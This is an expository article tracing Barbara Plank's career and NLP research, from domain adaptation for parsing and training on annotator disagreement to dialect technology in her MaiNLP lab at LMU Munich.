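# Barbara Plank: career and research from the Groningen doctorate to the MaiNLP lab at LMU Munich

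## Education and the Groningen doctorate on parsing unfamiliar text, to 2011

Barbara Plank is a computer scientist from South Tyrol, in northern Italy, who works in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to analyse and produce human language. According to her homepage, she holds the chair for AI and Computational Linguistics at LMU Munich, heads the Munich AI and NLP (MaiNLP) lab, co-directs the university's Center for Information and Language Processing and is a visiting professor at the IT University of Copenhagen. She is also the 2026 president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's international society, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's notice *Barbara Plank Becomes President of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026). Much of her research concerns language with little training data, including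 the dialects that her European project DIALECT covers.

### Origins and studies

Plank belongs to South Tyrol's German-speaking minority and speaks a dialect herself. Dialect and standard German coexist in the province, as the linguists Andrea Abel and Birgit Alber discuss in Academia Magazine, and young German speakers know the standard language from school and the media. In 2005 she earned a BSc in computer science at the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano, which counts her among its first computer science graduates. During that degree she chose an elective in computational linguistics. In *Barbara Plank*, a profile by the Danish research fund DFF, she recalls that the idea of giving computers language "fascinated me from the very first moment".

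Bernardi, an academic at the university in Bolzano, told the news site stol.it that the university has a long tradition in computational linguistics and launched an Erasmus Mundus master's programme some twenty years before the interview. Plank completed the European Masters Program in Language and Communication Technologies in 2007. LMU's *Language technologies for digital inclusion* (2023) describes her master's as an international programme that Bozen-Bolzano ran jointly with the University of Amsterdam. She finished both degrees cum laude, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*.

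### Annotation, parsing and domains

Most NLP systems of those years learned from examples that people had labelled. These labels are called annotations, and the ground truth is the single label for each item that training and testing treat as correct. A learning program adjusts numerical weights until its output on the training texts matches the labels as closely as possible. Researchers then measure its accuracy on annotated texts that they kept out of training.

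A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A dependency parser, the kind Plank mostly studied, links every word to its head, the word it depends on, and names the relation. In "They photographed the climbers on the ridge", "they" depends on "photographed" as its subject and "climbers" depends on it as its object. The phrase "on the ridge" could modify "climbers" or "photographed", and the parser has to choose one. Parsers are usually evaluated by labelled attachment score, the percentage of words with both the correct head and the correct relation.

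Annotation for parsing is slow, skilled work. According to the survey *Dependency Treebanks*, a parser proposed analyses for each sentence in the Alpino Treebank, a collection of analysed Dutch newspaper sentences, and a person selected the correct one as the ground truth.

Most parsers were trained on newspaper text, and their weights reflect it. Scientific prose contains many words that are new to these parsers and others that are used differently. For example, "binding" tends to be an adjective in reports about contracts and a noun in biochemistry. Grammar can also differ. In a dissertation passage quoted in the Natural Language Understanding Wiki's *Domain adaptation of syntactic parsers*, Plank cites work by Rimell and Clark, who argued that biomedical text differs from newspaper text mainly in vocabulary, while questions differ from it mainly in syntax.

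NLP researchers call this kind of text a domain. Domain adaptation means making a model trained on one domain work on another that has little or no labelled data. *What's in a domain?*, an Amsterdam thesis on machine translation, calls the concept poorly defined and distinguishes topic, genre, register and speaker, among other things. The vagueness mattered in practice because researchers who wanted training data from the right domain had to decide where that domain ended.

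### The doctorate

Plank was a doctoral student at the University of Groningen from September 2007 to October 2011. Her main adviser was Gertjan van Noord, the principal developer of the Dutch parser Alpino, and her co-adviser was John Nerbonne. The committee consisted of Joakim Nivre of Uppsala, Giorgio Satta of Padua and Bonnie Webber of Edinburgh, with Antal van den Bosch of Tilburg and Ted Briscoe of Cambridge as additional members. She received the degree cum laude at a ceremony on 8 December 2011. During the doctorate she organised a workshop on domain adaptation at the 2010 ACL conference in Uppsala.

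Domain adaptation had brought little improvement in parsing when Plank entered the field. In a 2007 competition on adapting dependency parsers without labelled data from the new domain, no team improved substantially on the best existing baseline. Nearly all such work dealt with data-driven parsers, which derive their whole model from annotated sentences. According to the University of Groningen's announcement of her defence, *Domain adaptation for parsing* (2011), her dissertation of the same name tested existing and new adaptation techniques on Alpino, a parser that uses a hand-written grammar. It also compared how much the performance of different parsers drops on new domains, and presented a measure of similarity for choosing training data automatically.

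### Alpino against two data-driven parsers

A hand-written grammar is meant to describe the whole language, so a grammar-driven parser should lose less accuracy on unfamiliar text than a data-driven one. Plank and van Noord tested this expectation on Dutch in *Grammar-driven versus Data-driven* (July 2010).

Alpino combines more than 800 grammar rules with a large hand-made lexicon and a set of heuristics for unknown words. The rules usually allow many analyses, and a statistical component trained on annotated sentences picks one, so Alpino is also partly a learned system. In a sample of 536 sentences, 45,011 analyses remained even after filtering. An arbitrary choice among them scored 76.56 on a measure of correct dependencies, the trained component scored 89.39, and the best available choice scored 95.74.

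The two data-driven parsers have no Dutch grammar. MST scores possible links between words and searches for the tree with the highest total score. Malt, which Nivre helped write, builds the tree through a series of small actions, using a classifier to predict each action from the current state.

Plank and van Noord trained all three parsers on the same 7,136 sentences from six Dutch newspapers. They first measured accuracy on newspaper text by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the sentences, testing on the remaining fifth and rotating. Then they ran the parsers on 95 Wikipedia articles in ten subject areas and on 186 texts from the Dutch Parallel Corpus in thirteen areas, including medicine, oceanography, pensions and political speeches.

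They introduced average domain variation to summarize how a parser's score changes outside newspaper text. It is the average difference between the parser's score on each domain and its newspaper score, with larger domains given more weight. If a parser scores 80 on newspapers, 78 on a domain of 3,000 words and 84 on one of 1,000 words, its average domain variation is (3 × (−2) + 1 × 4) / 4 = −0.5 points.

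| Parser | Newspaper score | Average change, Wikipedia | Average change, Dutch Parallel Corpus | Newspaper score without word information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpino (grammar-driven) | 90.76 | +0.81 | +0.22 | 89.36 |
| MST (data-driven) | 83.63 | −2.2 | −0.27 | 73.14 |
| Malt (data-driven) | 79.95 | +0.59 | +0.4 | 73.67 |

MST was affected most, and it differed significantly from both Alpino and Malt over the 23 domains. Alpino and Malt did not differ significantly from each other. These results support only half of the original expectation. MST, which is data-driven, was clearly less robust than the grammar-driven Alpino, but Malt, also data-driven, was about as robust as Alpino, though it started from a much lower level.

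How the parsers rank in domain sensitivity depends on the measure. In average domain variation, gains cancel losses, so a parser with large swings in both directions can score near zero. By standard deviation across the Dutch Parallel Corpus, Malt would be the most sensitive of the three (1.20, against 1.14 for MST and 1.05 for Alpino). Plank and van Noord rejected that statistic because it ignores the newspaper baseline and the size of each domain.

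The test annotations were Alpino's own output after hand correction, which may also have favoured it slightly, according to the paper. But the data-driven parsers, MST and Malt, also benefited from Alpino's grammar, because their part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and finer categories) came from Alpino. On a standard Dutch test file, those tags raised MST's score from 78.73 to 82.14.

In *Dutch Dependency Parser Performance Across Domains*, a longer version of the study, Plank and van Noord correlated parsing accuracy on the Wikipedia articles with simple properties of the text. Sentence length made almost no difference. The strongest predictor was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a statistical model of word sequences, here one built from the newspaper sentences. The correlations were −0.67 and −0.57 for the data-driven parsers and −0.33 for Alpino. Without two outlying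 articles, they shrink to −0.57 for MST, −0.34 for Malt and −0.12 for Alpino.

The authors excluded three articles about bicycle races from these figures because they were extreme outliers. On average, 86% of their text consisted of lists of past winners, in "sentences" of about six words. Alpino, which has heuristics for names and unknown words, parsed these articles very accurately, and Malt also did well, but MST had its lowest accuracy on them.

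That suggested MST was sensitive to changes in vocabulary, so the authors retrained all three parsers without features that mention specific words. On newspaper text, MST lost more than ten points, Malt about six and Alpino little more than one, although Alpino still had word information from its lexicon. MST's average change on Wikipedia, now measured against its lower baseline, shrank from −2.2 to −0.44, suggesting that its heavy reliance on particular words had made it more vulnerable when the vocabulary changed.

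### Choosing training text by similarity

If accuracy depends so much on familiar words, one remedy is to train on text that resembles the text to be parsed. In *Effective Measures of Domain Similarity for Parsing*, presented at the ACL conference in Portland in June 2011, Plank and van Noord (2011) chose such text without relying on domain labels. They split the corpora into single articles, ignored where each came from, ranked them by similarity to the article they wanted to parse, and trained MST on the closest ones. Earlier studies had mostly assumed that a text's domain was known and that data for it was available.

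They described each article by the relative frequency of its words, by its four-character sequences, and by its topics. The four-character sequences proved unstable. For the topics they used a topic model with 100 topics. A topic model is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. All three descriptions use raw text, so the ranking itself needs no annotation.

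Two such descriptions are lists of shares that add up to one, and there are several ways to compare them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ), measures how far a distribution p departs from a distribution m. It breaks down when m gives zero to something that occurs in p, which happens constantly with word counts. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both texts with their average:

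JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = ½ (p + q)

With logarithms to base 2 the result lies between 0 bits, for identical distributions, and 1 bit, for distributions that share nothing.

An invented article has topic shares p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for finance, politics and medicine. One candidate for training has shares (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The average of the two is (0.65, 0.25, 0.1), the KL terms are about 0.0105 and 0.0096, and the divergence is their mean, about 0.01 bits. Another candidate has shares (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), so the average is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Both KL terms are then 0.7 × log₂ 1.75 − 0.1 × log₂ 4, so the divergence is about 0.37 bits. The method selects the first candidate because its divergence is lower.

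Plank and van Noord also tried other distances, including the variational distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the shares. It did about as well as Jensen-Shannon.

The first English experiments used 2,034 annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles, with 22 of the longer ones as tests. With about 300 training sentences, selecting the training text at random gave an average score of 70.61, compared with 74.07 for selection by Jensen-Shannon divergence on words and 74.29 for variational distance on topics. At 19,200 sentences, the scores were 84.48, 84.94 and 84.94. The advantage over random selection disappeared once nearly the whole collection was in use, because there was almost nothing left to choose between.

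Selecting articles by human labels gave results close to random choice, and both automatic measures did significantly better. The labels were Webber's genres for the newspaper's articles, such as news, letters and essays, and the archive's 76 topic keywords. The comparison was somewhat uneven because genre labels do not rank articles within a genre, so the authors drew those articles at random. They suspected that the keywords were too fine-grained, but merging related ones did not help. The result also covers only one newspaper.

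For a harder test they added biomedical abstracts from the Genia collection and texts from the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of American English.

| Training data | *Wall Street Journal* | Brown | Genia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 86.58 | 73.81 | 83.77 |
| All three collections | 87.05 | 79.12 | 81.57 |
| Matching collection, known in advance | 87.50 | 81.55 | 86.63 |
| Selection by topics, variational distance | 87.11 | 81.76 | 86.77 |
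| Selection by words, Jensen-Shannon | 86.30 | 81.47 | 86.44 |

On biomedical text (Genia), the parser trained on all 77,000 sentences did worse than one trained on 19,000 random sentences. Selecting training data by topic beat the all-data parser on Genia with only 4,000 sentences, and on Brown and Genia it matched the parser built with knowledge of the source. Selecting by words did almost as well on those two, but did worse than random selection on the newspaper test.

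The Dutch experiment used a much larger pool of 51,454 articles, about 21 million words, from Wikipedia, the European Medicines Agency and the Dutch Parallel Corpus. People had annotated only 281 of these articles, so Alpino supplied the analyses for the rest. Both measures again clearly beat random selection on average across 30 test articles. They also helped two English part-of-speech taggers, which suggests the benefit extends beyond parsing.

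The method could choose only from texts that already had an analysis. If nothing in the pool resembled the new text, it would still return the nearest articles, and the measure gave no rule for how many to take. It compared vocabulary, so it could choose poorly for a domain with familiar words but unfamiliar sentence patterns, such as questions. It was also unclear why the method worked as well as it did. Words and topics led to largely different selections, overlapping by at most 41.6%, yet the resulting parsers scored about the same, and taking half the articles from each selection brought no gain. Plank and van Noord named divergence over syntactic patterns as one thing to try next.

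The scores are now out of date. MST reached 87.50 on newspaper text that was close to its training material and had hand-checked tags. In *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026) measured 88.0 for the current supervised parser Stanza on a different test, English web text. Two large language models, general-purpose systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict it, reached at most 73.2 with three parsed examples in the prompt and no further training. Selecting those examples by word-class patterns and sentence length instead of meaning raised the score by 1.9 points for one model and 2.7 for the other.

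Researchers still study how to select training data, now for language models rather than parsers. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the vocabulary of four web collections for training language models and finds distances of about 0.02 to 0.06 bits. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks training documents by their similarity to the tasks a model should perform and by default keeps the top 10% of the text.

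## Posts in Trento, Copenhagen and Groningen, and the first professorship, 2011 to 2022

Plank started as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Trento in December 2011, the month she received her doctorate, and stayed until June 2013. Her work there was part of LiMoSINe, a European project on the linguistic analysis of web text.

### Trento: relations between entities

With Alessandro Moschitti, she extended domain adaptation from parsing to relation extraction, the task of finding how the people, organisations and places in a text are connected. For example, a system should extract from a sentence containing "Google CEO Larry Page" that Page works for Google. Almost nobody had tried to adapt relation extractors to new domains.

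In *Embedding Semantic Similarity in Tree Kernels for Domain Adaptation of Relation Extraction*, Plank and Moschitti (2013) described a system that identifies the relation between two entities in a sentence. It takes the smallest part of the sentence's syntax tree that contains both entities and compares it with other such trees by counting the fragments they share (a tree kernel). A classifier uses these comparisons to choose a relation. In the basic version, fragments match only if their words are identical, so "governor from Texas" and "head of Maryland" have little in common, although both express the same kind of relation.

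Plank and Moschitti therefore let similar words match too. They derived the similarities from two billion words of web text with two methods. Brown clustering groups words by the words around them, and latent semantic analysis turns each word's contexts into a list of numbers that a program can compare.

They trained the system on news and tested it on broadcast conversations, telephone conversations and weblogs, without labelled examples from any of the three. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of extracted relations that are correct with the share of correct relations that it found. The score rose from 45.3 to 48.5 on broadcast conversations and from 34.0 to 37.8 on weblogs. It barely changed on telephone conversations (43.4 to 43.6), perhaps because hesitations and other features of speech made them too different from web text. The score on news also rose, from 46.0 to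 50.1.

One of the corrected errors involved the phrase "Dutch filmmaker". The news texts contained "Dutch citizen" but never "filmmaker", and the two nouns fell into the same cluster of similar words. But adding clusters to a version without syntax lowered its score on broadcast conversations from 45.0 to 41.2. Giving more weight to training examples that resembled the new domains, an idea close to Plank's 2011 selection of similar training text, brought little or no gain. In all these tests, the system was given the locations of the entities, which makes the task easier than it is in practice.

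### Copenhagen: training on disagreement

In August 2013 Plank moved to the University of Copenhagen's Center for Language Technology, where she became an assistant professor in September 2014. Her best-known work from these years, with Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard, is about part-of-speech tags such as noun and verb.

Even trained linguists disagree about some of these categories. Two existing collections of tagged tweets both contained the words "will you come out to the". One tagged "out" and "to" as adpositions, the class that includes prepositions, and the other tagged them as particles. Annotation projects usually settled such differences and kept one label as the ground truth. A tagger trained on that label is corrected as strongly for confusing a particle with an adposition as for confusing a noun with a verb, although people rarely disagree about nouns and verbs.

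In *Learning part-of-speech taggers with inter-annotator agreement loss*, Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) made the correction depend on how often people confuse the two tags. They first drew 500 new tweets and had two people tag each one with the same twelve categories. The annotators, who had no guidelines and did not discuss difficult cases, agreed on 88% of the words.

The second step was to count, for every pair of tags, how often one annotator chose the first tag and the other annotator the second. For annotators A₁ and A₂ and tags t₁ and t₂, the confusion probability is the average over the two directions:

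P(t₁, t₂) = ½ [P(A₁ = t₁, A₂ = t₂) + P(A₁ = t₂, A₂ = t₁)]

Suppose a sample has 1,000 words. For 30 of them A₁ chose particle and A₂ chose adposition, and for 10 they chose the reverse. The confusion probability is ½ (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.02. If noun and verb were confused only once in each direction, their confusion probability is 0.001.

The third step used this table in training. The tagger was a structured perceptron, a program that tags a sentence with its current weights w and changes them only after a mistake. It adds the features of the correct tagging, Φ(x, y), and subtracts those of its own wrong one, Φ(x, ŷ). Plank and colleagues multiplied that change by a factor γ:

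w ← w + γ(ŷ, y) [Φ(x, y) − Φ(x, ŷ)], where γ(ŷ, y) = 1 − P(ŷ, y)

In the example, γ is 0.98 for particle and adposition and 0.999 for noun and verb, so confusing the first pair changes the weights slightly less than confusing the second. The differences are small when probabilities are taken over all words, as they are here. If two annotators agree on 88% of words, γ cannot fall below 0.94 for any pair of tags.

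Only the 500 tweets needed two annotators. The training data came from the two existing Twitter collections, which had one label per word. With the weighting, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.6% and from 83.8% to 84.3% on two sets of tweets from a third collection. On 200 tweets that the Copenhagen group had tagged itself, it rose from 82.7% to 83.3%. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other ways of preventing the tagger from fitting its training data too closely, and the weighted version was more accurate in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points.

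These gains are modest, since 0.6 points on the 200 tweets amounts to about 18 of their 3,064 words and symbols. The largest gain came on tweets that the researchers had also used to decide how long to train. A simpler variant, which used only how well people agreed on the correct tag and not the tag the program had predicted, did much worse than ordinary training on tweets from the two training collections.

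Two other programs also used the new tags as input. One divided sentences into phrases, and its F1 score rose from 76.20 to 76.42 on one test set and from 68.49 to 68.97 on another. It improved on noun and verb phrases in both sets but gave mixed results on prepositional phrases, where the confusion between adpositions and particles matters most. The other program, which looked for names of people, places and organisations, gained 0.1 and 0.19 points on two test sets and lost 0.25 on a third.

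Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman had earlier proposed removing hard cases from the data. The Copenhagen method kept them, which helps when there is little annotated text. But it still produced a single tag for each word, and the tests counted only one tag as correct.

### Are disagreements random?

Down-weighting disputed labels makes most sense if the disputes follow a pattern. If annotators disagree because they make mistakes, better instructions and more checking would be the natural remedy. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard examined which of these explains annotator disagreement in *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, a short position paper for ACL 2014.

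They had people with linguistics degrees tag newspaper text, transcribed speech and tweets, again without guidelines. There were 500 sentences or tweets of each kind, each with two sets of tags. They then ranked the tag pairs by how often annotators confused them and compared the rankings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.644 between speech and newspaper text and 0.869 between speech and tweets. Annotators repeatedly confused adposition and particle in "get out", adjective and noun in "stone lion", and pronoun and determiner in "my house".

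People without linguistic training showed a similar pattern. On a crowdsourcing site, 177 workers labelled 14,619 words of tweets, with at least five labels collected per word. Their confusions correlated at 0.493 with those of the experts on newspaper text. The correlation between French social media and English tweets was only 0.288, though still statistically significant. The evidence for a common pattern is therefore much stronger across kinds of English text than across languages.

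A common pattern does not prove that both answers are reasonable, since many people can make the same mistake. Plank and her co-authors tested this separately by searching newspaper text for words that had different tags in identical surroundings. Three annotators with doctorates in linguistics then judged whether each tag was plausible in its context. About 20% of the conflicting tags were real errors. Because annotators agreed on most words, the team estimated that errors made up less than 2% of all annotations.

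They also showed ten of the disputed examples to nine linguistics faculty members, who disagreed about the right analysis of eight. A classifier that used word forms to separate errors from debatable cases reached an F1 score of only about 70% for errors. Because there were so few errors to find, they concluded that such filtering was often not worth the effort.

They recommended keeping systematic disagreement in the data. Guidelines can make annotators choose the same tag for "social" in "social media", but a model trained on those tags learns one linguistic convention as if it were a fact. Plank returned to this argument in 2022, when she introduced the term "human label variation".

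### Groningen: neural taggers and old baselines

Plank went back to Groningen as an assistant professor in April 2016, and the post became permanent a year later. By then neural networks were replacing the kinds of model she had used in her doctorate. Much of her work in this period was on how well the networks handled rare words, small datasets and unfamiliar text.

Plank, Søgaard and Goldberg (2016), in *Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging*, tested a bidirectional long short-term memory network on 22 languages. This type of network processes a sentence step by step in both directions, carrying information forward from earlier steps, so the tag of a word can depend on the whole sentence. A smaller network of the same type processed the characters of each word, which helps with endings and with words that did not occur in training.

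Adding characters to whole words raised the network's average accuracy from 92.37% to 96.00%. Characters alone gave 94.29%. TnT, an older statistical tagger, averaged 94.61%, so the network beat it only when it used both words and characters. Word representations learned beforehand from other text raised the network's average to 96.50%.

The new element was that the network had to predict how common each word was as well as its tag. Frequency was expressed as the whole-number part of the logarithm of the word's count in the training data. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs once belongs to class 0 and one that occurs 1,000 times to class 6. Training minimised the sum of the two errors, which discouraged the network from representing rare and common words in the same way. Average accuracy was practically unchanged at 96.52%, but accuracy on words absent from the training data rose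 from 83.48% to 87.98%.

TnT remained better with very little training data in most language families, though the network did well from about 500 sentences. The network's performance fell more than TnT's only when over 30% of the labels were replaced with wrong ones. This noise was artificial, so the result does not settle how such networks respond to the systematic disagreements of 2014.

Plank wrote the second study with Sebastian Ruder, then at the Insight Research Centre in Galway and the company Aylien. *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift* (Ruder and Plank, 2018) compared recent neural methods for domain adaptation with techniques from 1995 to 2010. Ruder and Plank objected that researchers often tested new methods on a single task or against weak baselines, and hardly ever against these older techniques.

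Two of the older techniques train models on new text that the models label themselves. In self-training, a model adds its most confident predictions to its training data, so it can reinforce its own mistakes. Tri-training uses three models, and when two agree on the label of a new example, the third trains on that example.

Tri-training is slow because it needs three separate models. Ruder and Plank designed a multi-task version in which the three share most of their parameters, and a penalty keeps two of them from relying on the same features. It needed about a third of the memory and trained five to six times faster. They tested the methods by classifying Amazon reviews of a new type of product as positive or negative, and by tagging five kinds of web text after training on newspaper text.

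| Method | Reviews, average accuracy | Tagging, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.14 | 90.54 |
| Classic tri-training (2005) | 79.05 | 90.92 |
| Asymmetric tri-training (2017) | 78.39 | 90.39 |
| Multi-task tri-training (new) | 79.15 | 90.40 |
| FLORS, a specialised tagger (2014) | – | 91.53 |

The new method scored highest on reviews, by a tenth of a point, but did slightly worse on tagging than no adaptation. Classic tri-training beat the recent neural methods on both tasks, but FLORS, which relies more on context and less on the identity of each word, did better on average in tagging. FLORS had a particular advantage with familiar words in an unfamiliar role, where none of the self-labelling methods worked well. Self-training failed on tagging, in line with negative results Plank had reported in her dissertation.

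Ruder and Plank described their experiments as negative and reported averages over five or ten runs, since a single run of a neural network can give misleading results. The 2016 tagger study had used one fixed random seed throughout.

### The IT University of Copenhagen

Plank became an associate professor at the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU) in May 2018 and a full professor in July 2021. From October 2020 to March 2022 she headed ITU's master's programme in data science, after leading the committee that developed it.

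Two grants supported her research there. The first was an Amazon Research Award in 2018, one of six in Europe, according to her curriculum vitae. ITU reported that she worked with Amazon's Alexa team in Aachen to help digital assistants understand commands. The project used transfer learning, in which a model applies what it has learned from one task or dataset to another.

In 2019 she won a Sapere Aude grant, which Denmark's independent research fund (DFF) awards to research leaders. About 10% of applicants received one. Her project, MultiVaLUe, developed methods for extracting information from text in smaller languages, which have few or no labelled examples. It applied these methods to analysing the skills that Danish employers demand, in collaboration with the national agency for the labour market and recruitment. Plank told DFF that the grant would let her build an independent research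 group.

Her curriculum vitae also lists two much larger sums for which she was a co-applicant. The Danish Data Science Academy received 184.3 million kroner (about €24 million) from Novo Nordisk and the Villum Foundation. Denmark's Pioneer Centre for AI has a budget of 354 million kroner (about €47 million) for 2021 to 2034, and she co-led its group on language and speech until 2023.

In 2020 and 2021 Plank advised the Danish government's language technology initiative. She chaired the 2019 Nordic conference on computational linguistics in Turku and co-chaired the programme of the next one, in Reykjavik. She was vice-president and then president of the Northern European Association for Language Technology (NEALT). She dates the presidency to 2021–2022 in one part of her CV and to 2022–2023 in another.

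### The first shared task on disagreement

A competition that Plank helped organise in 2021 used both the crowd labels from 2014 and the tagger from 2016. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) describe it in *SemEval-2021 Task 12* as the first common test for methods that learn from disagreement. It had five datasets, each of which kept the labels of many people: tagged tweets, phrases that may or may not refer to something already mentioned, pairs of jokes, and two collections of images.

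The organisers scored systems in two ways. The hard score, F1, compared a system's answers with a single correct label for each item. The soft score compared the system's probabilities with a soft label, a distribution derived from all the annotators' answers. If seven out of ten people call a word an adjective and three call it a noun, the simplest soft label is (0.7, 0.3). The soft score was cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the soft label and q is the system's prediction. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a prediction of (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.61 and a prediction of (0.99, 0.01) scores 1.39. Both predictions give "adjective" the higher probability, but the second scores worse because its probability is much higher than the share of annotators who chose that label.

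For four datasets the organisers trained the same model twice, once on the majority label and once on the soft label.

| Data | Average labels per item | F1, majority label | F1, soft label | Cross-entropy, majority label | Cross-entropy, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged tweets | 16.37 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 2.263 | 1.084 |
| Phrases, new or already mentioned | 11.87 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 0.397 | 0.273 |
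| Outdoor scenes (LabelMe) | 2.50 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 2.833 | 1.691 |
| Small images (CIFAR-10H) | 51.10 | 64.6 | 69.8 | 2.610 | 1.052 |

A better soft score is unsurprising for a model trained on soft labels. The gain in F1 is more informative because F1 counts only the single correct answer as right. The distribution of people's labels evidently contained information that the majority vote discarded.

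The task was less successful as a competition. More than 100 groups signed up, but only one submitted results. That group's tagger reached an F1 score of only 12.5. The group beat the organisers' models on one dataset, CIFAR-10H, with a score of 76.9, using a stronger image network trained on majority labels. On that dataset, a better model therefore helped more than using the disagreement had helped the organisers.

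*Beyond Black & White*, a related paper by Fornaciari, Uma, Plank and colleagues, combined the two kinds of label by training a model to predict the usual single answer and, as a second task, the distribution of the annotators' answers. The 2016 tagger had similarly learned word frequency alongside tags. The shared task continued with a third edition, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025).

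## The Munich chair and the MaiNLP lab, 2022 to 2026

Plank took up her chair at LMU Munich in April 2022 and became co-director of the Center for Information and Language Processing the same year. She told LMU in 2023 that she had come mainly to work with other researchers on AI and language, and to be nearer to South Tyrol. She said it was nice to move "a little closer," though she did not see it as going home.

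She kept her Copenhagen professorship part-time until December 2024 and has been a visiting professor there since 2025. ITU lists the visit as running until the end of 2027, for research with Peter Sestoft and Rob van der Goot.

### The lab

The MaiNLP lab (pronounced "myNLP") describes its aim as "human-facing NLP". It wants models that handle variation in language better, treat people more fairly and account for the different ways people label the same text.

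In August 2025 MaiNLP listed a lecturer (Diego Frassinelli), a junior research group leader (Michael Hedderich), three postdocs (Silvia Casola, Siyao Peng and Robert Litschko) and fourteen doctoral students. Two of the students were external, at Siemens and a Fraunhofer institute, and one was an affiliate from Amsterdam. Co-supervisors at other universities included Anna Korhonen in Cambridge, Raquel Fernández and Wilker Aziz in Amsterdam, van der Goot in Copenhagen and Alessandro Vietti in Bolzano.

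Former members have gone to universities and companies. Yang Janet Liu became an assistant professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and three doctoral students from Plank's Copenhagen group, Max Müller-Eberstein, Elisa Bassignana and Mike Zhang, became postdocs in Denmark. Maria Barrett went to Silo AI and Katya Artemova to Toloka AI.

The lab's funders are the European Research Council (ERC), the Danish fund DFF, the Bavarian state government, the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) and the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation. The institute funds KLIMA-MEMES, which, according to MaiNLP's *Projects* page, examines how humorous images about climate change affect political decisions.

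### DIALECT

The ERC project DIALECT began in October 2022. It has a Consolidator Grant. Such grants provide up to two million euros over five years, according to LMU (2024).

The project deals with variation in both the input and the labels. Most German dialects have no standard spelling, and there is little text from which a model could learn them. Annotators also differ in how they label data, and a single ground truth hides those differences. According to *Natural Language Understanding for non-standard languages and dialects*, the project's description in the EU research database CORDIS, handling both kinds of variation would reduce the amount of training data that models need.

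In its first years the project produced a survey of existing text collections for small Germanic languages and dialects, and several new datasets for Bavarian. One is a treebank of grammatically analysed sentences. Another has labels for the names of people, places and organisations. A third consists of requests to digital assistants, such as "wake me at seven", in which a system has to recognise the intent (set an alarm) and the detail it needs (the time).

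The lab later also studied speech. MCML's *Research Group Barbara Plank* describes Betthupferl, a test set by Verena Blaschke and colleagues with four hours of read speech in Franconian, Bavarian and Alemannic dialects and half an hour in Standard German. Each dialect recording has one transcript in dialect and one in Standard German. When the team had speech recognisers transcribe the dialect recordings into Standard German, the best one sometimes changed dialect grammar to Standard German grammar but often stayed close to the dialect construction.

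### What dialect speakers want

Little was known about whether dialect speakers wanted such technology. In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) asked speakers of German dialects and of Low German, a recognised regional language. Their online questionnaire ran for three weeks in September and October 2023. Of the 441 people it reached, 327 spoke a dialect and finished the questionnaire. Most of their dialects are spoken in Germany (72%), Switzerland (14%) or Austria (6%).

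Respondents rated on a five-point scale how useful they would find each technology for their own dialect.

| Technology | In favour |
|---|---|
| Virtual assistant that understands spoken dialect | 71% |
| Transcription of spoken dialect into Standard German | 61% |
| Transcription of spoken dialect into written dialect | 58% |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 52% |
| Translation from dialect into Standard German | 52% |
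| Virtual assistant that answers in dialect | 48% |
| Reading dialect text aloud | 47% |
| Search engine that understands dialect | 43% |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34% |
| Translation from dialect into a foreign language | 25% |
| Spelling or grammar checker for dialect | 25% |

Respondents generally preferred technology that understands dialect to technology that produces it, and they favoured speech over text. Several worried that a machine would get their own dialect wrong. They most opposed spellcheckers (59% against), in some cases because they want their spelling to show exactly how they speak. Two thirds write their dialect at least occasionally, mostly in text messages, but nearly as many oppose a standard spelling for it.

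Opinions also differed by region. Among Swiss respondents, 87% wanted an assistant that understands dialect. Low German speakers viewed spellcheckers more favourably than other respondents from Germany and Austria did, which fits the fact that Low German already has several spelling systems.

The sample was not representative. Respondents were recruited through social media, mailing lists, dialect societies and word of mouth, and about a third were active in preserving their dialect. Leaving these activists out barely changed the order of preference. The survey asked what people would find useful, which may differ from what they would use, and only 31% said suitable technology would make them speak or write their dialect more often.

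### After ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after DIALECT started, changed the project's plans. The original aim was mainly to improve transfer learning from large languages to dialects. According to the CORDIS progress report for the period to March 2025, the researchers are now also studying how to adapt large language models (LLMs) efficiently, whether these models contain separable parts, and how the way they split text disadvantages dialects.

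In one of the lab's studies of such parts, Philipp Mondorf, Sondre Wold and Plank looked for the small subnetworks that a language model uses for ten operations on strings of characters. The subnetworks for similar operations overlapped, and the researchers could combine subnetworks to perform more complex operations. The tasks were artificial, so applying this research to dialects would still take much more work.

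### Human label variation

Plank set out the project's case on labels in a position paper, *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022). The paper extends the argument of her 2014 papers on part-of-speech tags to the whole process of building a model.

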